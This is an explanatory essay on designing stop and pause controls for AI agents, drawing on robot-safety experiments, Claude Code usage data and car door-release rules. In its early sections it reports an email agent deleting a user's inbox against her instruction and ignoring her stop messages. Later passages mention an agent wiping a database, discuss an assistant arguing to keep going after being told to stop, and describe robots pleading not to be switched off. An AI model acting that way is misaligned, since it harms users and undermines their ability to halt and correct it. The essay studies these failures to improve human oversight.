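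- Kate Crawford, a researcher at the University of Southern California, told a technology conference that it had deleted the entire inbox, according to Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*.

According to the agent's apology, it trashed and archived "hundreds" of emails. That wording may explain some of the disagreement, because an archived email still exists and mail services usually keep a trashed one for a while before erasing it. But the agent's text is weak evidence of what it did, and a count from the mail service would be better. It is fairly safe to conclude that the agent removed many emails from the inbox without permission, but it is unclear how many Yue lost for good.

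Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake" and said that weeks of success with the toy inbox had made her overconfident. As a precaution, she had already deleted every instruction to be proactive that she could find in the agent's files. Despite her expertise, the fault still occurred and her typed commands didn't work.

Yue's technical knowledge probably helped her end the incident. She knew that the agent was running on the Mac mini rather than on her phone, and how to kill its processes once she got there. Someone who had installed the same agent by following a video might have kept typing messages to it.

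### From a question to a command

Yue began with a question, although the agent was already acting against her instruction. This is a sensible way to interrupt a person. A colleague asked "What are you doing?" will normally pause to answer, which stops the work and lets the asker find out whether there is a problem without accusing anyone. An agent can receive a question without pausing, and Yue's kept running commands.

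Her second message was an order, but "that" could refer to any of several commands, and the agent might have moved on to another by the time the model received the message. She first used the word "stop" at 6:02, two minutes after her question. An agent that halts only when it detects this word would have kept running for those two minutes, enough time for Dana's assistant to go through 60 messages.

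Nikos and Isabel also stopped describing the problem and gave a bare order. This worked for them but not for Yue, because the two machines failed for different reasons. Alexa could not act on a complaint and only needed a command it recognised. Yue's messages were already clear enough for any current language model, so better wording was unlikely to help. A typed message can wait unread while an agent is busy. Neither machine showed why it was failing, so the users saw only that it was still going and responded with blunter language.

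Blunter language is a reasonable first attempt, but Yue lost more time trying it before she went to the computer. A designer could prevent this delay by having the agent pause whenever a message arrives during a task, even if it is only a question. If the message is harmless, the agent can resume.

Two cases aren't enough to show that most people escalate in this order, and Yue's became famous because every message failed. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* also says she twice ordered the agent to stop, which leaves out her earlier question and "Do not do that". A researcher who counted only explicit stop commands would also miss these early messages.

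### How often Claude Code users interrupt

Usage data can capture ordinary sessions that nobody posts about. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which covers Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and changing software. Anthropic measured interruptions per turn. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it.

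New users of Claude Code, with about ten sessions behind them, interrupted it in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%. At the time, Claude Code asked permission before each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval. About 20% of new users' sessions ran with full automatic approval, compared with over 40% of experienced users'.

People who trust the agent more also interrupt it more. Anthropic's explanation is that new and experienced users supervise differently. New users check each action before it happens, so they have little need to interrupt later. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong or needs redirecting. They may also have a better sense of when to step in.

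This is plausible, but other explanations also fit the data. People who dislike the agent stop using it, so those who stay long enough to become experienced may have differed from the start. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and Anthropic found that people interrupt more often as tasks become more complex. The Decoder concluded from the same figures that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The rate nearly doubles, but even experienced users let about 91 turns in 100 run without intervening.

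Most of these interruptions are probably routine corrections rather than emergencies like Yue's. Anthropic describes interrupting as a way for users to give feedback while Claude is working. For example, a programmer who sees the agent editing the wrong file interrupts it, types a correction and lets it continue. The programmer is often at a keyboard with the work on the screen, and half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds.

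The stakes are usually lower too. In a separate sample of nearly a million tool calls from the many products that run on its models, Anthropic classed only 0.8% as apparently irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This figure is an estimate because Claude made the classifications. Dana's 200 messages would all count as irreversible.

Claude Code's users are also unusual. They chose to install a coding agent, and they use it a lot. In a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic found that average use was 20 hours a week. Not all users are trained programmers, but even a beginner who spends 20 hours a week with one program will soon know how to interrupt it. Dana may use her assistant for only a few minutes a day and never need to stop it until it writes to her clients.

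The interruption rate also doesn't measure how well people catch faults. For that, we would need to know which turns went wrong. If 9% of turns went wrong, users who interrupted 9% of turns could have caught every fault, or they could have missed every fault and interrupted only turns that were going well.

The agent ended some turns itself by asking a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. These questions give the user a chance to object without first noticing a fault, but only if the agent asks at the right moment. Yue's agent didn't ask before it started working on her inbox.

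### Approving a dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to measuring how often people miss a dangerous action. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent in a practice environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. They recorded whether the tester approved the command but never let it run.

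Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Those who saw the command early in a session refused about 17% of the time, but those who saw it after 50 or more earlier requests refused only about 5% of the time. The testers faced the fault without warning, as the drivers in Pollard's simulator did, but they didn't have to remember or find a control because they could refuse the request in front of them. Most approved it anyway, which suggests that they had failed at the first step, noticing the fault.

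The experiment may exaggerate the problem. The testers had no files of their own at risk, and someone with a real project to lose might read more carefully. Anthropic also published the result to support a product change. Its automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. But real users may not read every request closely either. In the company's data from ordinary use, they approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate is not a failure in itself, but Anthropic suspects that many people approve them by reflex.

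People are more willing to object when the agent shows them a whole plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, such as preferring a different way to write the program. Still, a plan to "send this message to 200 clients" would have given Dana a better chance to notice the mistake than 200 separate requests to send a message.

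In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. Users who keep the default no longer approve actions one by one, because the automated check reviews each action instead. February's interruption rates predate this change and may be out of date. The change should spare people many requests that they would have approved without reading. But when the automated check misses a harmful action, the user's first chance to object may come after the agent has started.

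## Getting people to stop early enough

When people can object only after a machine has started, the harm it does depends partly on how quickly they respond. Engineers measured such responses to industrial robots in the 1980s. Technicians often stood within reach of a robot's arm to program or repair it, and an arm that moved unexpectedly could crush them against a fixed object.

### Perceiving, deciding and moving

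Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, divided a person's response into three stages. The person perceives the movement as possibly dangerous, decides whether to press the emergency stop, and moves a hand to the button. The total response time is the sum of the three:

*T* = *T*(perception) + *T*(decision) + *T*(movement)

Perception typically takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, or longer if the arm is hard to see. Movement time depends on the button's size and distance (Fitts's law).

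The person has to finish all three stages before the arm arrives. The time available is the arm's distance divided by its speed, though the paper misprints this as speed divided by distance. An arm 20 cm away moving at 25 cm per second arrives in 0.8 seconds.

In this model, people get hurt either because they respond too late or because they mistakenly decide that nothing is wrong. A better-placed button helps only people who have decided to press it.

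The machine also takes time to respond. *Systems Considerations on Robot End Effector Speed as a Risk Factor* (Etherton, 1987) added the time the robot's controller and brakes need. For an agent, the equivalent is the time until the program registers the command and any running tool call ends.

Helander and colleagues ran a pilot experiment with nine men aged 20 to 60. In each trial, a robot arm moved to a target and back 20 to 30 times and overshot three times. The men had to hit a button when they saw it overshoot. When the arm moved at 15 cm per second, they reacted in about 400 milliseconds and it overshot by 6 cm. At 45 cm per second, they reacted in about 250 milliseconds, but it overshot by 10.9 cm. The faster movement was easier to notice, but the quicker reactions didn't make up for the extra speed.

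They also cite a Japanese experiment in which people pressed a button to make a robot rise, but it moved towards them instead. On average, people took 0.53 seconds to stop it. Someone two standard deviations slower would take 1.42 seconds, during which an arm moving at 14 cm per second travels just under 20 cm. The Japanese researchers suggested that a technician's face might be 20 to 30 cm from the robot, so at that speed even someone this slow should stop it before it hits them. At 25 cm per second, the limit in the American standard, the arm would travel about 35 cm and hit the technician.

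The Japanese calculation is a good example for designers because it allows for slow people, not just average ones. But the figures are rough. *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations* (Helander and Karwan, 1987) reports that only eleven people took part, and that they stopped the robot by releasing a button they were already holding, so they didn't have to find or reach for a control.

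### People who were waiting for a fault

These reaction times are close to the best people can do. The men in the pilot had no other task, knew exactly where the arm should stop and had practised on two faults. They had been told to press the button when the arm overshot, so they had little to decide.

Similar experiments prepared people even more thoroughly. In *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, Collins (1989) told twelve men that the robot was newly installed and often malfunctioned, and had them practise twenty stops before he began recording. Helander and Karwan warned that people soon expect faults if they come too often in an experiment, so a proper test of the decision to stop would take long sessions in which little goes wrong.

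The drivers in Pollard's simulator had no such preparation, and most of them crashed or took over 90 seconds to control the car. Ninety seconds is more than 200 times the slowest average in the pilot. The drivers also had a harder task, since they had to steer and think of an unfamiliar remedy. But hand speed can't explain a gap this large, so most of the delay must come from working out what is happening and what to do about it.

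*A study of human performance in the event of an unexpected robot motion* (Beauchamp, 1989) used conditions more like those at work. Five students and four industrial workers monitored a robot while doing another task. The arm travelled further before they stopped it when the other task was more demanding, when the light was dim (10 lux) and when the movement began at the edge of their vision. Increasing the light above 100 lux made no further difference. Beauchamp recommended a speed limit of 17 cm per second for work near a robot that doesn't stop automatically when the technician lets go of a switch.

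*Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots* (1987) raises the possibility that a busy person will not notice the fault at all. In 27 of 36 robot-related injuries in Sweden, the injured person was adjusting, repairing or programming a machine, so most of them had something else to attend to.

An agent's users are often even less attentive, because people delegate a job so they can do something else. Dana is reading her email while the assistant sends messages from another screen. If she noticed the problem a minute sooner, 30 fewer clients would get the message, while tapping a tenth of a second faster would make no difference.

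Safety standards limit a robot arm's speed when someone is working nearby, which gives people more time to stop it. An agent program could similarly slow down actions that are hard to reverse. For example, it could send the first three of 200 messages and wait a minute before sending the rest.

Slowing a machine has a drawback, however, because slow machines look harmless. Helander and Karwan describe an experiment by Nagamachi in which students stood as close to an approaching robot arm as they thought safe. When the arm moved at 46 cm per second, they typically chose 19.5 cm. At 14 cm per second, they let it come within 1.3 cm. Students in a university laboratory may have felt safer than factory workers would, but slow agents could also look harmless. If an agent deleted a file every ten minutes overnight, its user would have plenty of time to stop it but little reason to check on it.

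### When stopping is worth it

Someone who notices something odd still has to decide whether it is a fault. Helander and colleagues treat this as a problem in signal detection theory, which describes how people make yes-or-no decisions from uncertain evidence. Pressing the button when the machine is working properly is a false alarm, and not pressing it when the machine is misbehaving is a miss. Demanding more evidence before pressing reduces false alarms but increases misses.

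How much evidence workers should demand before stopping a robot depends on how common faults are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If restarting the robot is awkward and managers want to "keep the line moving", workers may wait for too much evidence and miss real faults. This would explain why people tend to let a process run when it is hard to restart.

Comparing the expected losses from stopping and from continuing gives the best point to stop. Let *p* be the probability, given what Dana has seen so far, that the assistant is doing something wrong. Let *F* be the loss from a needless stop, and *M* the loss from a miss, meaning the harm that stopping now would have prevented.

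If Dana stops the assistant, she loses *F* only if it was working properly, so her expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If she lets it run, her expected cost is *p* × *M*. Stopping is better when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Suppose Dana would spend 120 minutes apologizing if she failed to stop a faulty assistant, and would lose ten minutes if she stopped it needlessly, because it would have to start again. She should then stop it if she thinks the probability of a fault is above 10/130, or 7.7%. If she can instead pause and resume it, losing only half a minute, the threshold falls to 0.5/120.5, or 0.4%.

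| Type of stop | Cost of a needless stop | Cost of a miss | Stop when a fault is more likely than | Needless stops that cost as much as one miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses the work | 10 minutes | 120 minutes | 7.7% | 12 |
| Pause that keeps the work | 0.5 minutes | 120 minutes | 0.4% | 240 |

The difference matters because early evidence is usually weak. Suppose one job in a thousand goes wrong, and a puzzled reply from a client is ten times as likely when the job has gone wrong as when it hasn't. After such a reply, the probability of a fault is only about 1%. That justifies a pause but not a stop that throws away the work. If Dana can stop the job only by throwing away the work, she is right to hesitate, and telling her to be more decisive would be bad advice. The designer should give her a way to stop that loses less work.

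The threshold also rises as the job goes on, because *M* covers only the harm Dana can still prevent. When 20 of the 200 messages are left, a miss might lose her 12 minutes instead of 120. The thresholds would be about 45% for the more disruptive stop and 4% for the pause. So Dana should be quickest to stop the assistant at the beginning, when she has the least evidence that anything is wrong.

People don't do this arithmetic. Helander and Karwan report that in several studies people adjusted their threshold less than they should have, given the consequences of errors and the frequency of faults. Making a pause twenty times less disruptive probably won't make people pause on evidence twenty times weaker.

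*A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast with Human Decision Cost* tested this more directly by varying the penalty for a wrong decision, along with the robot arm's speed and how clearly it stood out. Nine men had to stop the arm when it moved unexpectedly, and the researchers recorded how often they failed to respond and how far the arm travelled. A designer could run the same kind of test on an agent by showing two groups of people the same fault and giving one group a stop that discards the work and the other a pause.

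People may also underestimate how likely a fault is. In a mock building fire described in GTRI's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), people followed a guide robot that had already proved unreliable. The researchers had even told some of them that it had broken down. If Dana trusts her assistant this much, she may read a client's puzzled reply and still think nothing could be wrong.

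### What a cheap pause can and cannot do

A pause lets the user investigate without the time pressure that Yue was under, but it only helps if people know that they can easily resume and won't lose their work. Dana will hesitate to press a button marked "Stop" if she believes it will delete her draft, even if it won't. With a label such as "Pause (keeps your work)", she can see before she presses it that her draft is safe. Resuming must be just as easy as pausing, with one tap and no need to explain the job again. If a pause ever loses her work, she will hesitate longer next time.

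Some jobs can go wrong if they are paused for half a minute. If an agent is on the phone to a restaurant, the person at the other end may hang up. If it is buying concert tickets, they may sell out. The designer should warn users of this beforehand, or arrange the work so that the agent reaches such steps only after the user has checked the plan.

A pause only helps once someone suspects a fault, so it would probably not have saved the database that an agent wiped in nine seconds. It may also leave the agent with access to the user's accounts. That is fine when Dana wants to check a list of recipients, but not if she thinks someone has taken control of the assistant. The paused screen should therefore offer a full stop that withdraws the agent's access. Dana can then pause first and decide whether she needs the full stop while nothing is being sent.

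The 240 needless pauses in the table are a break-even figure, and fewer would be better. Someone who has paused an agent 50 times and found nothing wrong may stop bothering, much as people who had seen many permission requests became less likely to refuse a dangerous one. Showing users what the agent is doing while it runs can avoid some of these pauses.

### Machines that plead

People sometimes hesitate to switch off a machine because it seems alive. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), people played a board game for eight minutes with iCat, a small robot with a movable face. They knew they would then have to switch it off with a dial, and that this would erase its memory and personality forever. When the time came, the robot begged them not to.

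Bartneck and colleagues analysed 38 of their 49 participants, all of whom switched the robot off. They took 34.5 seconds on average if it had been agreeable and given good advice in the game, compared with 11.8 seconds if it had been neither agreeable nor clever. Turning the dial took only a second or two, so they spent most of this time hesitating or listening. The two groups had only eight and eleven members, and times varied widely. The robot begged everyone not to switch it off, so the experiment shows the effect of its earlier behaviour and not of the begging.

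In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 people each spent about ten minutes with Nao, a humanoid robot, and then heard over a loudspeaker that they could switch it off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot then begged to be left on and said it was scared of the dark.

When the robot pleaded, 13 of 43 people left it on, compared with 1 of 42 when it was silent. Those who tried to switch it off waited an average of 10.0 seconds when it pleaded and 4.7 seconds when it was silent. Of the 14 people who left the robot on, eight said they felt sorry for it and six said they didn't want to act against its will.

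After the plea, people waited an average of 14.4 seconds if the robot had been businesslike until then, compared with 6.2 seconds if it had joked and talked about itself. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that a sudden show of fear from a businesslike machine confused people. Times in that group also varied widely, so a few very slow participants may have raised the average.

Some people were reluctant to switch Nao off, and its button made the task harder. Nao shut down only after a long press, much like the keyless cars, while a short press produced a status report. Of the 71 people who tried to switch it off, 35 needed more than one attempt.

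People would probably be less reluctant to stop a machine in an emergency than participants were in these experiments. Neither robot was doing any harm, so even slight sympathy or curiosity could be enough reason to leave it on. Horstmann's participants were also explicitly given a choice, and three of them cited this as their reason for leaving the robot on. Someone whose emails were being deleted would have a much stronger reason to act.

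An agent built on a language model is more likely to give practical reasons for continuing than to say it is afraid of the dark. Suppose Dana says "stop" and the assistant replies that it has nearly finished and that stopping now could leave some people with half a message. That reply makes a needless stop seem more harmful and a fault seem less likely, and both are reasons to wait. Neither experiment tested such arguments, but they could well work better than pleading, because they might be true.

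The safest design halts first and explains afterwards. The agent program should carry out the stop without asking the model, and the model should not be able to reply until the tool calls have ended. If stopping has left something half done, the assistant can then tell Dana and offer to finish it. This design also follows ISO's rule that people shouldn't have to weigh the consequences before they press an emergency stop.

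The way a machine shuts down can affect people too. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, asked 40 students to sort screws while an industrial robot arm moved as if watching them, and then to turn it off. When all its motors cut out at once, 17 of 20 students described the movement in terms such as "dying". When the arm slowly folded itself up first, only 3 of 20 described it negatively, and most said something like "going to sleep".

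Oberlender and Erel asked about this after the students had pressed the switch, so the study doesn't show that an abrupt shutdown makes people reluctant to press it, though it might the next time. But a gentle shutdown takes time, and in an emergency the gentleness isn't worth the delay. A software agent can be both quick and gentle by ending its tool calls immediately and leaving any polite closing words until afterwards.

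### What the agent has to show

The men in the pilot could spot an overshoot of a few centimetres because they knew where the arm was supposed to stop. An agent's user also needs to see what the agent is doing alongside what it was asked to do. "Working on it" gives Dana nothing to compare. "Telling your sisters: 14 of 200 messages sent" would show her the mistake at a glance, because 200 is far too many messages for a group of sisters.

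The display also has to reach people who are looking elsewhere. Beauchamp's participants were slower to stop movements that began at the edge of their vision, and Dana isn't looking at the right screen. A running count at the top of every screen would help, and so would a sound when the assistant starts something it can't reverse. Dana would still miss both if her phone were in her bag, which is a reason to delay large, irreversible jobs until she has looked at the plan.

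More information can make people pay less attention. Yue understood the commands that her agent posted to the chat, but most people would see only a stream of code and soon ignore it. People also start to ignore frequent alerts, so the agent should save them for actions that are irreversible or unusually large.

A quiet agent can also mislead people. Sugimoto and Kawaguchi, cited by Helander and Karwan, listed five reasons a robot might be standing still: someone has pressed the emergency stop, someone has paused it, it has broken down, its program is waiting for a condition, or it has finished. Even experienced operators struggled to tell these apart and to know when it was safe to approach. In another of Nagamachi's experiments, students judged it completely safe to reach under a robot arm that had paused for three or four seconds, though Nagamachi thought the robot should have been switched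 off first.

An agent that shows no activity may have finished or crashed, or it may be waiting for permission or another service. If it is waiting, it can start again while the user believes the job is over. The display should therefore show why the agent is inactive and what will restart it.

These suggestions extrapolate from robot arms and a few incidents, so designers should test them with real users of agents. They also depend on someone looking. Etherton suggested warning devices for robots, and an agent program can go further by pausing itself when something looks wrong. A simple rule could compare the number of recipients with the number on Dana's usual messages to her family, and pause before the first message goes out to 200 people. Such a rule will produce false alarms, but if Dana can clear each one with a glance and a tap, she can put up with a good many of them.

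## Making the stop control easy to find and hit

Someone who has noticed a fault and decided to stop the machine still has to find a control and press it. Experiments on emergency buttons deal mostly with size, shape and position. These affect how quickly people stop a machine, but knowing that a control exists and where it is has a much larger effect.

### Size and distance

Fitts's law, which Helander and colleagues used for the last stage of their reaction-time model, estimates how long a hand takes to reach a target:

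*T* = *I* × log₂(*D*/*S* + 0.5)

*D* is the distance to the target, *S* is its width, and *I* is a constant, here 100 milliseconds. Suppose a stop button is 30 cm from someone's hand and 2.5 cm wide. Then *D*/*S* is 12, the logarithm of 12.5 is 3.64, and the movement takes 0.36 seconds. For a button half as wide, *D*/*S* is 24 and the time rises to 0.46 seconds.

Because the formula is logarithmic, halving the button's width or doubling its distance adds only about a tenth of a second. On a phone, too, a thumb 6 cm away takes about 0.27 seconds to reach a button 1 cm wide and 0.36 seconds to reach one half as wide. The formula leaves out the time people spend looking for the button.

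Collins measured these movements on a teach pendant, the hand-held box that technicians use to program a robot. Manufacturers were putting the stop button on the front, top or sides, and no experiment had shown which was best. Twelve men aged 21 to 30 held a mock pendant and watched a robot repeat a task. They kept three fingers on a touch pad until the robot moved erratically, then let go and hit the stop button. Each man tested every combination of ten button positions and two diameters three times, for a total of 60 recorded stops.

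The fastest average was 0.110 seconds, for a large button on the front, and the slowest was 0.169 seconds, for a small one on the left side. Averaging the positions on each surface gives these times:

| Surface of the pendant | 1-inch button (2.5 cm) | Half-inch button (1.3 cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Front | 0.115 s | 0.128 s |
| Right side | 0.140 s | 0.146 s |
| Left side | 0.153 s | 0.167 s |
| Top | 0.160 s | 0.166 s |

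Collins recommended putting the stop button on the same surface as the other keys, probably because the hand then doesn't have to change direction. He also recommended a diameter of more than half an inch, but the smaller button slowed the men by only about a hundredth of a second on average, far less than Fitts's law predicts. Perhaps the men could aim less carefully because the buttons stood 1.6 cm above the surface. A flat button on a screen requires more precise aim.

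A failed press delays the stop more than a slightly longer reach does. In a 1986 experiment comparing common emergency buttons on machinery, people activated an unguarded button faster than a guarded one, and with fewer failed attempts. A mushroom-shaped button 3 inches (7.6 cm) across did better than an unguarded 7/8-inch (2.2 cm) one, and redesigning the surface of the mushroom head could further reduce failed presses in adverse conditions.

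### Hundredths of a second and tens of seconds

The best and worst buttons in Collins's experiment differed by 0.059 seconds. In that time, a robot arm moving at 25 cm per second travels about 1.5 cm, and Dana's assistant, which sends a message every two seconds, would usually send nothing.

In the driving simulator, by contrast, hearing a short explanation of the gear selector and experiencing the fault once made a difference of more than a minute, about a thousand times the time difference between Collins's buttons.

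A designer with limited time should therefore make sure people know where the stop is before adjusting its size. Collins's participants had already practised 20 stops, so his experiment could not show what happens when people don't know where the stop is.

### Door releases that people could not find

In cars with electrically powered door latches, occupants normally press a button to open the door, but if the car loses power, they need a separate mechanical release. This release raises the same problem as a stop control, because people have to find an unfamiliar control in an emergency.

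*Tesla's electronic doors are forcing a rethink of car safety rules* (Kovac, 2026) describes a Tesla Model 3 owner whose car caught fire after a head-on collision. The electronic door controls failed and the owner couldn't find the manual release, so they climbed into the back and escaped through a window.

The front release on that model is a lever just in front of the window switches, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which reviews the owner's complaint. The driver had presumably reached for those switches many times. The owner's manual shows where the lever is, but the lever in the illustration has no label. The manual also cautions people to use the lever only when the car has no power or when otherwise necessary. Owners who follow this advice get no practice, and passengers are unlikely to have read the manual.

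Even someone who knows that a car has a manual door release may not find it. *Tesla's dangerous doors* describes an off-duty firefighter, Max Walsh, who reached a burning Tesla Model Y in northern Virginia. He had dealt with electric car fires before and knew that the doors might have no power and that the manual releases could be hard to find. He smashed the window and reached inside, burning himself, but still could not find the release.

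A mechanical door release can be harder to reach from the back seat. Michigan Public's *China bans hidden car door handles, a design popularized by Tesla* (2026) reports that in some Teslas, a back-seat passenger has to remove a speaker cover and pull a cable. The 2022 Model 3 has no mechanical release for its rear doors.

Bloomberg linked at least 15 deaths to crashes in which a Tesla's doors would not open. That count includes cases where rescuers could not open the doors from outside, so it doesn't show how many people failed to find a mechanical release. But Bloomberg's *Trapped Tesla Driver's 911 Call* reports that many owners and passengers are unfamiliar with these releases.

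### What regulators have required

In July 2026 NHTSA refused the Model 3 owner's request for a defect investigation covering about 179,000 cars. It had found only one complaint in its databases about a concealed release, and that was about the owner's own car. The federal standard for door locks and latches also doesn't regulate the location or labeling of mechanical releases. But the agency acknowledged that a hard-to-find release could trap people, and it granted a separate request to begin work on a new rule.

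Having only one complaint is weak evidence that drivers can find the lever, because few of them will ever need it. An agent's developer could make the same mistake by treating a lack of complaints about the stop button as proof that it works.

The American rule may take years. A lawyer at Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety told Kovac that the rule was not on the 2026 regulatory agenda and that other vehicle safety rules had taken up to 15 years. A House committee had advanced a bill to require accessible mechanical releases inside cars with electronic latches, but neither chamber had passed it by late July. NHTSA was separately investigating Model Y door handles, according to Electrek's *NHTSA denies Tesla door-release defect petition, opens new door rules* (2026). The investigation began after parents reported that children had been trapped in the back seat when the car's 12-volt system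 failed.

China has moved faster. Its mandatory door handle standard takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Li, 2026, *China tightens vehicle safety rules with new door handle standard*). Newly approved models must comply fully by January 2028, and already approved models by January 2029. Every door except the tailgate will need a mechanical handle inside and out.

The standard is specific about how people should be able to find and use the inside handle. Gasgoo's *Mandatory Standard for Auto Door Handles Released with Comprehensive Details* lists these requirements:

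- The handle must be visible and unobstructed, on the door or within 300 mm of its edge.
- It must have a permanent graphic label, at least 10 mm by 7 mm, that contrasts strongly with the background.
- People must be able to open the door without tools, by working the handle once or repeatedly.
- A mechanical handle must withstand a force of 200 newtons, roughly the weight of 20 kg, so that it doesn't break when someone pulls it in a panic.

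Cars already on the road are getting a simpler remedy. In August 2026 Tesla and eight other carmakers announced recalls of about 4.3 million vehicles in China, most of them because people might struggle to find or use the emergency releases. According to Global Times' *Tesla to recall 3 million EVs in China over door-handle risk* (2026), the Chinese regulator objected that the releases were similar in colour to the surrounding trim. AsiaOne's *Tesla and others begin record vehicle recall in China* (2026) reports that Tesla is adding warning labels and updating its software so the windows open automatically after a collision. No carmaker had told NHTSA of plans for a similar recall in the United States.

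The labels help people who are looking for the release. The software update opens a window, which helps people who never find the release, as well as rescuers and children. Agents likewise need both a stop that people can see and an automatic pause for when nobody presses it.

### A switch for people who let go or clench

When a robot moves unexpectedly, a technician standing beside it may be too startled to reach for a button. Technicians who work inside a robot's safety fence therefore hold an enabling switch, and the robot can move only while they press it.

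The older version, the dead-man switch, has two positions. Releasing it stops the robot, but someone who tightens their grip in fright keeps the robot moving. Control Design's *Machinery Safeguarding Design* points out that such a switch can get the operator killed.

IDEC's *What is a 3-position enabling switch?* describes the modern version, which stops the robot either way:

1. When nobody is pressing the switch, the robot can't move.
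2. When the technician presses it lightly, the robot can move.
3. When the technician squeezes it hard, the robot stops. It stays stopped as the grip relaxes, until the technician lets go completely and presses lightly again.

Without that last precaution, a technician who clenched the switch and then relaxed would set the robot moving again. Technicians may hold the switch for hours, so the force required also matters. According to Fukui, Matsumoto and colleagues in *Ergonomic Necessity of Three-position Enabling Switches in the Safety of Machinery*, the international standard allows a holding force of at most 10 newtons, about the weight of a one-kilogram bag of sugar. Squeezing the switch into its third position must take at least twice the holding force, so that slight changes in grip don't keep interrupting the work.

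There is little published evidence for the design. A note in an American robot safety standard, which Fukui and colleagues quote, says that according to tests, people in an emergency either let go or grip harder, but it gives no figures. Fukui and colleagues work for IDEC, which sells the switches, and report no experiment of their own. Other research has found that people instinctively tighten their grip when something unexpectedly pulls an object from between their fingers, which makes clenching plausible. But the designer doesn't need to know how many people do each, because the switch stops the robot in both cases.

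Workers can defeat a switch that they have to hold. ABB offers an optional feature that detects whether a hand, rather than something like an elastic band, is holding its switch in the middle position. This suggests that some workers do use such workarounds.

An agent could use the same principle for short, irreversible jobs. For example, Dana might hold her thumb on the screen while the assistant sends three messages to her sisters, and lifting it would stop any messages not yet sent. But she wouldn't hold it there for seven minutes, and requiring her to hold it for every job would defeat the purpose of delegating.

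More generally, designers should list the opposite things a startled user might do and make each of them safe. When an agent is controlling the browser, one user might grab the mouse and another might hammer on the keyboard. Either action should pause the agent, and it should stay paused when the user lets go. Closing the window is harder to interpret, because people also do this when they are happy to leave a job running. After the window closes, the agent could pause before its next irreversible action and ask whether to continue.

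### Where agents put their stop

Chat apps commonly turn the send button into a stop button while the model is writing. This follows Collins's advice, since the button is next to the other controls and near the user's hand. But it changes back when the model stops writing, so someone who taps twice in a hurry could stop the answer and then send a half-written message. The stop button also usually appears only in its own conversation, so a user who has moved to another screen can't see it.

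Coding agents that run in a terminal, a window for typed commands, often use a key instead. In Claude Code, for example, pressing Escape interrupts the agent. The key is always in the same place, so a practised user can press it without looking. But nothing on the keyboard shows that Escape stops an AI agent, and the key works only while the terminal window is active. It suits people who use the agent for 20 hours a week better than people dealing with a misbehaving agent for the first time.

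Agents that operate a browser or a whole computer typically show a stop or takeover button in a panel near the work. The button is easy to find while the user is watching, but if the user opens another program, it may cover the panel.

The most prominent button on a smart speaker may not stop it. The Amazon Echo has a button that turns off its microphones. Pressing it in a panic doesn't stop whatever Alexa is doing, and the device can no longer pick up a spoken "stop".

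Agents that people reach through an ordinary messaging app may have no dedicated control at all, as Summer Yue found.

Aldebaran's *PEPPER*, a guide to the company's humanoid robot, describes a stop button on the robot itself, under a soft cover that people can press through. The button stays down, and the robot can't start, until someone unlocks it. Anyone standing next to Pepper can use it, unlike the phone app that an employee apparently tried on the dancing restaurant robot. TechCentral.ie argues that a stop should never depend on one employee's handset. However, Pepper doesn't save its data when someone presses the button, which could make people hesitate.

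The lock screen is a good place for an agent's stop control on a phone. Music players already put a pause button there, so people can use it without opening the app, and a running agent could have one too. Resuming should require a passcode, but pausing should not, because the worst a stranger could do by pausing is delay a job.

### Choices for the designer

Keeping the stop button visible all the time is safer than showing it only while the agent is working. A button that appears only during work saves space and shows that something is running, but users have fewer chances to learn where it is. It also disappears if the program wrongly registers the agent as finished, even if messages are still going out. Pressing an always-visible button when nothing is running should do no harm and show "Nothing is running", which also lets people practise. People may stop noticing a button that never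 changes, so it should stand out more when a job starts.

The stop should have the same colour and symbol on every device and stay in the same corner, even though a watch and a laptop can't have identical layouts. It should also control the same jobs, so that Dana can press the button on her phone to pause a job she started on her laptop. When several agents are running, one press should pause them all, and she can then choose which to resume. She may not know which agent is causing the trouble, and finding out takes longer than restarting the others.

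Factory stop buttons don't need labels because workers already recognise a red button on a yellow background. Stop buttons for agents have no equally familiar symbol. The stop square and pause bars from music players are probably the best candidates, but a short label is worth the space until people have learned what the button does.

**The agent should pause on the first press and ask for confirmation afterwards.** If a box asks "Are you sure?" first, Dana has to find a second button while the assistant keeps sending. The resume button should be away from the stop button, so that repeated taps don't restart the job. Requiring a long press instead of a confirmation box is also a poor choice, because people may press too briefly, as drivers of keyless cars did when they tried to turn off the engine.

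**Protection against accidental presses.** Whether to put the stop behind a cover or a menu depends on how often people press it by accident, how often they need it, and how much harder the guard makes it to use. Suppose Dana pauses her assistant by accident once a month and loses half a minute each time, or six minutes a year. Suppose also that she faces one serious fault a year and would lose 120 minutes if she failed to stop it. A guard that prevented every accidental press would still waste more of her time than it saved if it made her fail to stop the fault more than 5% of the time, because 5% of 120 minutes is six minutes.

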